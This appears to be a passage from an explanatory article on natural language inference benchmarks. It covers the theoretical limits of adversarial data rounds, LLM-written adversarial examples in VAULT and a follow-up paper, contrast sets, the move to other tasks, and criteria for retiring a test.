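Further rounds don't guarantee a better result. Shirali and colleagues prove that for any number of rounds, three or more, and any mixing proportions, there is a task on which the error stays at around ε². This happens because the model can forget corrections from earlier rounds. In an even mixture of 20 parts, for example, each part makes up only 5% of the data, so a model allowed an error ε of 5% could get one part entirely wrong, repeating every mistake that an earlier round had exposed.

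This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that NLI in particular will stall. It also depends on several assumptions:

- The models must be flexible enough to fit a large number of examples with arbitrary labels. The formal condition is a VC dimension of at least 8/ε², or 3,200 if ε is 5%, which large neural networks easily meet.
- Some model in the class must be able to label everything correctly. If some labels are wrong or disputed, the prospects are worse, because the collected data increasingly consists of mislabelled examples.
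- Data is unlimited, and annotators find every error. Real collection is less thorough, so these assumptions make the negative result stronger.
- ε stays the same, so later models are no better at learning than earlier ones.

The last assumption matters most for ANLI, where much of the progress came from replacing BERT and RoBERTa with stronger pretrained models. The theorem limits what new data alone can guarantee. A test builder needs to know whether a new round would separate models, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

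Shirali and colleagues also simulated the process on two popular datasets, and their results suggest that the stall can happen in practice. They show that a two-level design, which runs several such processes and combines their models, can reduce the error to around ε³, but it would be much more complicated to organise.

### Letting language models write the attacks

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *VAULT*, replaced the people in ANLI's procedure with language models. Their target was RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa, trained on SNLI. Each round has five steps:

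1. For each SNLI premise, a search finds similar SNLI examples with each of the three labels.
2. Llama 4 Scout reads these examples and writes a new hypothesis for a chosen label.
3. The target model labels the new pair, and the program discards the pair if the answer matches the intended label.
4. Gemma 3, Phi-4 and Qwen3 label the remaining pairs. The program keeps a pair only if all three choose the intended label.
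5. The target model trains on a mixture of these pairs and the original SNLI data.

About 30,000 candidates from each search method yielded roughly 6,000 usable pairs. In one comparison, Gemma approved 16,147 pairs, but only 6,438 of them also passed the other two judges. Approval by a single model is therefore weak evidence that a label is right.

Kazoom and colleagues report that training on these pairs raised RoBERTa-base's accuracy on ANLI from 75.04% to 80.95%. Accuracy also rose by about 4 points on SNLI, to 92.60%, and by about 17 points on MultiNLI, from 54.67%. The researchers list 77.07% on ANLI for the same model after extra training on GNLI, a set of about 685,000 model-written pairs.

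These ANLI figures aren't comparable with other published results. The larger RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues trained on SNLI and MultiNLI averaged about 31% over the three rounds, and *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* reports 71.4% for GPT-4o. A small model trained only on SNLI would not normally beat GPT-4o on ANLI. VAULT's table also lists 57.87% for T5-XXL, a far larger model trained on GNLI. Kazoom and colleagues don't state which ANLI rounds or split they used, or whether they merged any labels.

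The MultiNLI starting score is also odd, since 54.67% is about what a model can get from MultiNLI hypotheses alone. Some of the 17-point gain may have come from correcting whatever had lowered that score. The paper also describes its best mixture both as four new examples for each original one and as four original examples for each new one, which would make the experiment hard to repeat.

Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, added a way to choose which failures to train on. They group the target model's verified errors into clusters of similar examples, such as errors involving negation or numbers. A small neural network then decides which clusters to use. After retraining, it receives a reward:

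G = gain on hard examples − β₁ × loss on ordinary examples − β₂ × share of the data budget used.

The constants β₁ and β₂ set the weights of the two penalties. Over repeated rounds, the network should learn to choose the clusters that help most. This is sensible because many errors are redundant. In the paper's comparisons, the full method scored 80.95% on ANLI, compared with 76.50% for choosing clusters at random and 78.20% for choosing single examples without clusters.

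However, the later paper's main NLI results are identical to VAULT's in every cell, so the two papers don't provide independent evidence. VAULT also scored 80.95% without clusters or a selection network, so it is unclear whether choosing failures adds anything. The later paper also reports that SmolLM2-360M, a very small model, scored 67.18% on ANLI without fine-tuning. This is higher than the 61.6% scored by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, which is another sign that the ANLI test set was not the usual one.

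Both papers use the method to build training data. If it were used to build a test set, every judge would score 100%, because a pair is kept only if all the judges approve it. The test might still expose weaknesses in small models, but it couldn't measure models as strong as the judges, and it would leave out any pair that even one judge found too hard.

Model-written attacks can also bring back old artefacts. Given a premise about children smiling and waving at a camera, Llama wrote the contradiction "The children are asleep," using the same method as SNLI's crowdworkers. People should therefore label the final test items.

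### Small edits that change the label

Builders can also keep the old test and add contrast sets, which Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. An expert makes small changes to a test item that alter its correct label, without looking at a model's output. Because the changes are small, a cue that gave the right label for the original will often give the wrong one for the edited items.

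The next table shows how this works for NLI. The first row is an SNLI pair, and the other two premises are invented. The hypothesis is always "A man is drinking juice."

| Premise | Correct label | Every hypothesis word in the premise? |
|---|---|---|
| An older man is drinking orange juice at a restaurant. | Entailment | Yes |
| An older man is watching a woman drinking orange juice at a restaurant. | Neutral | Yes |
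| An older man is drinking coffee at a restaurant. | Contradiction | No |

A hypothesis-only model gives all three pairs the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. A model that relies on word overlap gets the first pair right but wrongly labels the second "entailment" too.

The main score is consistency, the proportion of sets in which the model gets every pair right. The hypothesis-only model scores zero. Random guessing would get all three pairs right about 4% of the time (1/27). Consistency is usually lower than accuracy. A model that got 90% of pairs right, with independent errors, would be consistent on only 73% of sets of three. Results should therefore include both figures.

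The contrast-set paper covers ten datasets for tasks such as reading comprehension and sentiment analysis. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items than on the original tests, even though nobody had chosen the edits to fool a model. Producing about 1,000 edited items took roughly one person-week, though this varied widely between datasets. Srikanth and Rudinger made a very similar test for NLI by rewriting the premises of SNLI pairs.

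Contrast sets take little work to build, and they don't favour models that differ from a particular adversary. But they cover only the changes experts think of, and they keep the old test's topics and style. They can show that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit. Strong models may soon pass them too. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing the sets before a test is released, when existing models are less likely to influence the choice of edits.

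### Leaving NLI for other tasks

Most large developers have already switched from NLI tests to other tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists 52 tests for which OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had reported scores by August 2025, and none is an NLI test. Since 2023, these developers have mainly added tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge, images and tool use.

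Deveci and Ataman counted a test as solved once a model from any of the three companies reached 80%. The next table combines their list of tests with the release years of the 25 that remained unsolved.

| Release year | Tests | Reached 80% by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 18 | 16 |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 |

They conclude that models had passed 80% on nearly all the tests released before 2025, but their figures show 24 of 34. Half the 2024 tests were still unsolved the following August. Models have improved a lot since then, so probably far fewer tests are unsolved now. The 80% threshold is also a rough measure of saturation, because it doesn't account for a test's ceiling or the differences between the best models.

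A harder task can reveal more differences between strong models, but it may no longer measure the same ability. A difficult science test requires both inference and specialist knowledge, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't tell what follows from a text. For someone who used NLI to check the faithfulness of summaries, the closest replacement on the list is FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a model's answers are supported by a source document.

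New tasks have shortcuts too. DROP, one of the 52 tests, has questions about numbers in a paragraph, and the most common answer to its "How many" questions is 2. In its questions about the order of events, the events usually happened in the order the paragraph mentions them. A test builder who switches from NLI to another task still needs to run baselines that are given only part of the input.

Deveci and Ataman also found that developers tend to stop reporting a test once their models do well on it. The three companies often choose different tests, which makes their models hard to compare.

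### Deciding when to retire a test

Builders should prepare for a test's retirement when they release it, because some of the evidence is hard to recover later. They should record:

- every annotator's label for each item, which shows how far disputed labels limit the top score
- the accuracy of models that see only the hypothesis or only the premise
- the exact version of any model used as an adversary or filter, and scores for several models that had no such role
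- the prompts, the scoring code and each model's answer to every item
- a baseline that others can easily repeat, such as BERT fine-tuned on MultiNLI

It also helps to keep some items from the same collection private. If later models do much better on the public items than on the private ones, contamination is a likely cause.

A test is no longer useful for ranking the best models when their scores are within a point or two of the maximum the labels allow and item-by-item comparisons can't separate models that clearly differ on other NLI tests. The builder should then read about 100 of the best models' remaining errors and try a few hundred contrast items before choosing a replacement.

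| Finding | Next step |
|---|---|
| The best scores are close together but far below the ceiling | Keep the test, since better models may separate |
| Most of the remaining errors involve disputed labels | Collect more labels and rescore the models |
| Models fail when small edits change the label | Add contrast sets |
| Models pass the edits, but people can still fool them | Collect a new round against several different models |
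| People can rarely fool the models with valid examples | Move the strongest models to a harder task |

Model-written attacks can supply candidates for a new round, as long as people label them and the builder doesn't require other models to agree.

A retired test can still serve as a regression check, which shows whether a change to a model has damaged something that used to work. For example, Min and colleagues added graphs to GPT-4o's prompts, which raised its HANS score but lowered its MultiNLI score. Anyone who had stopped running MultiNLI would have missed the drop.

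The items whose results have changed matter more than the overall score, as they do when comparing two models. Kiela and colleagues advise testing models on every earlier round and on good ordinary test sets, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight.

Small models are the other reason to keep an old test, since some of them still score close to chance on HANS or ANLI.
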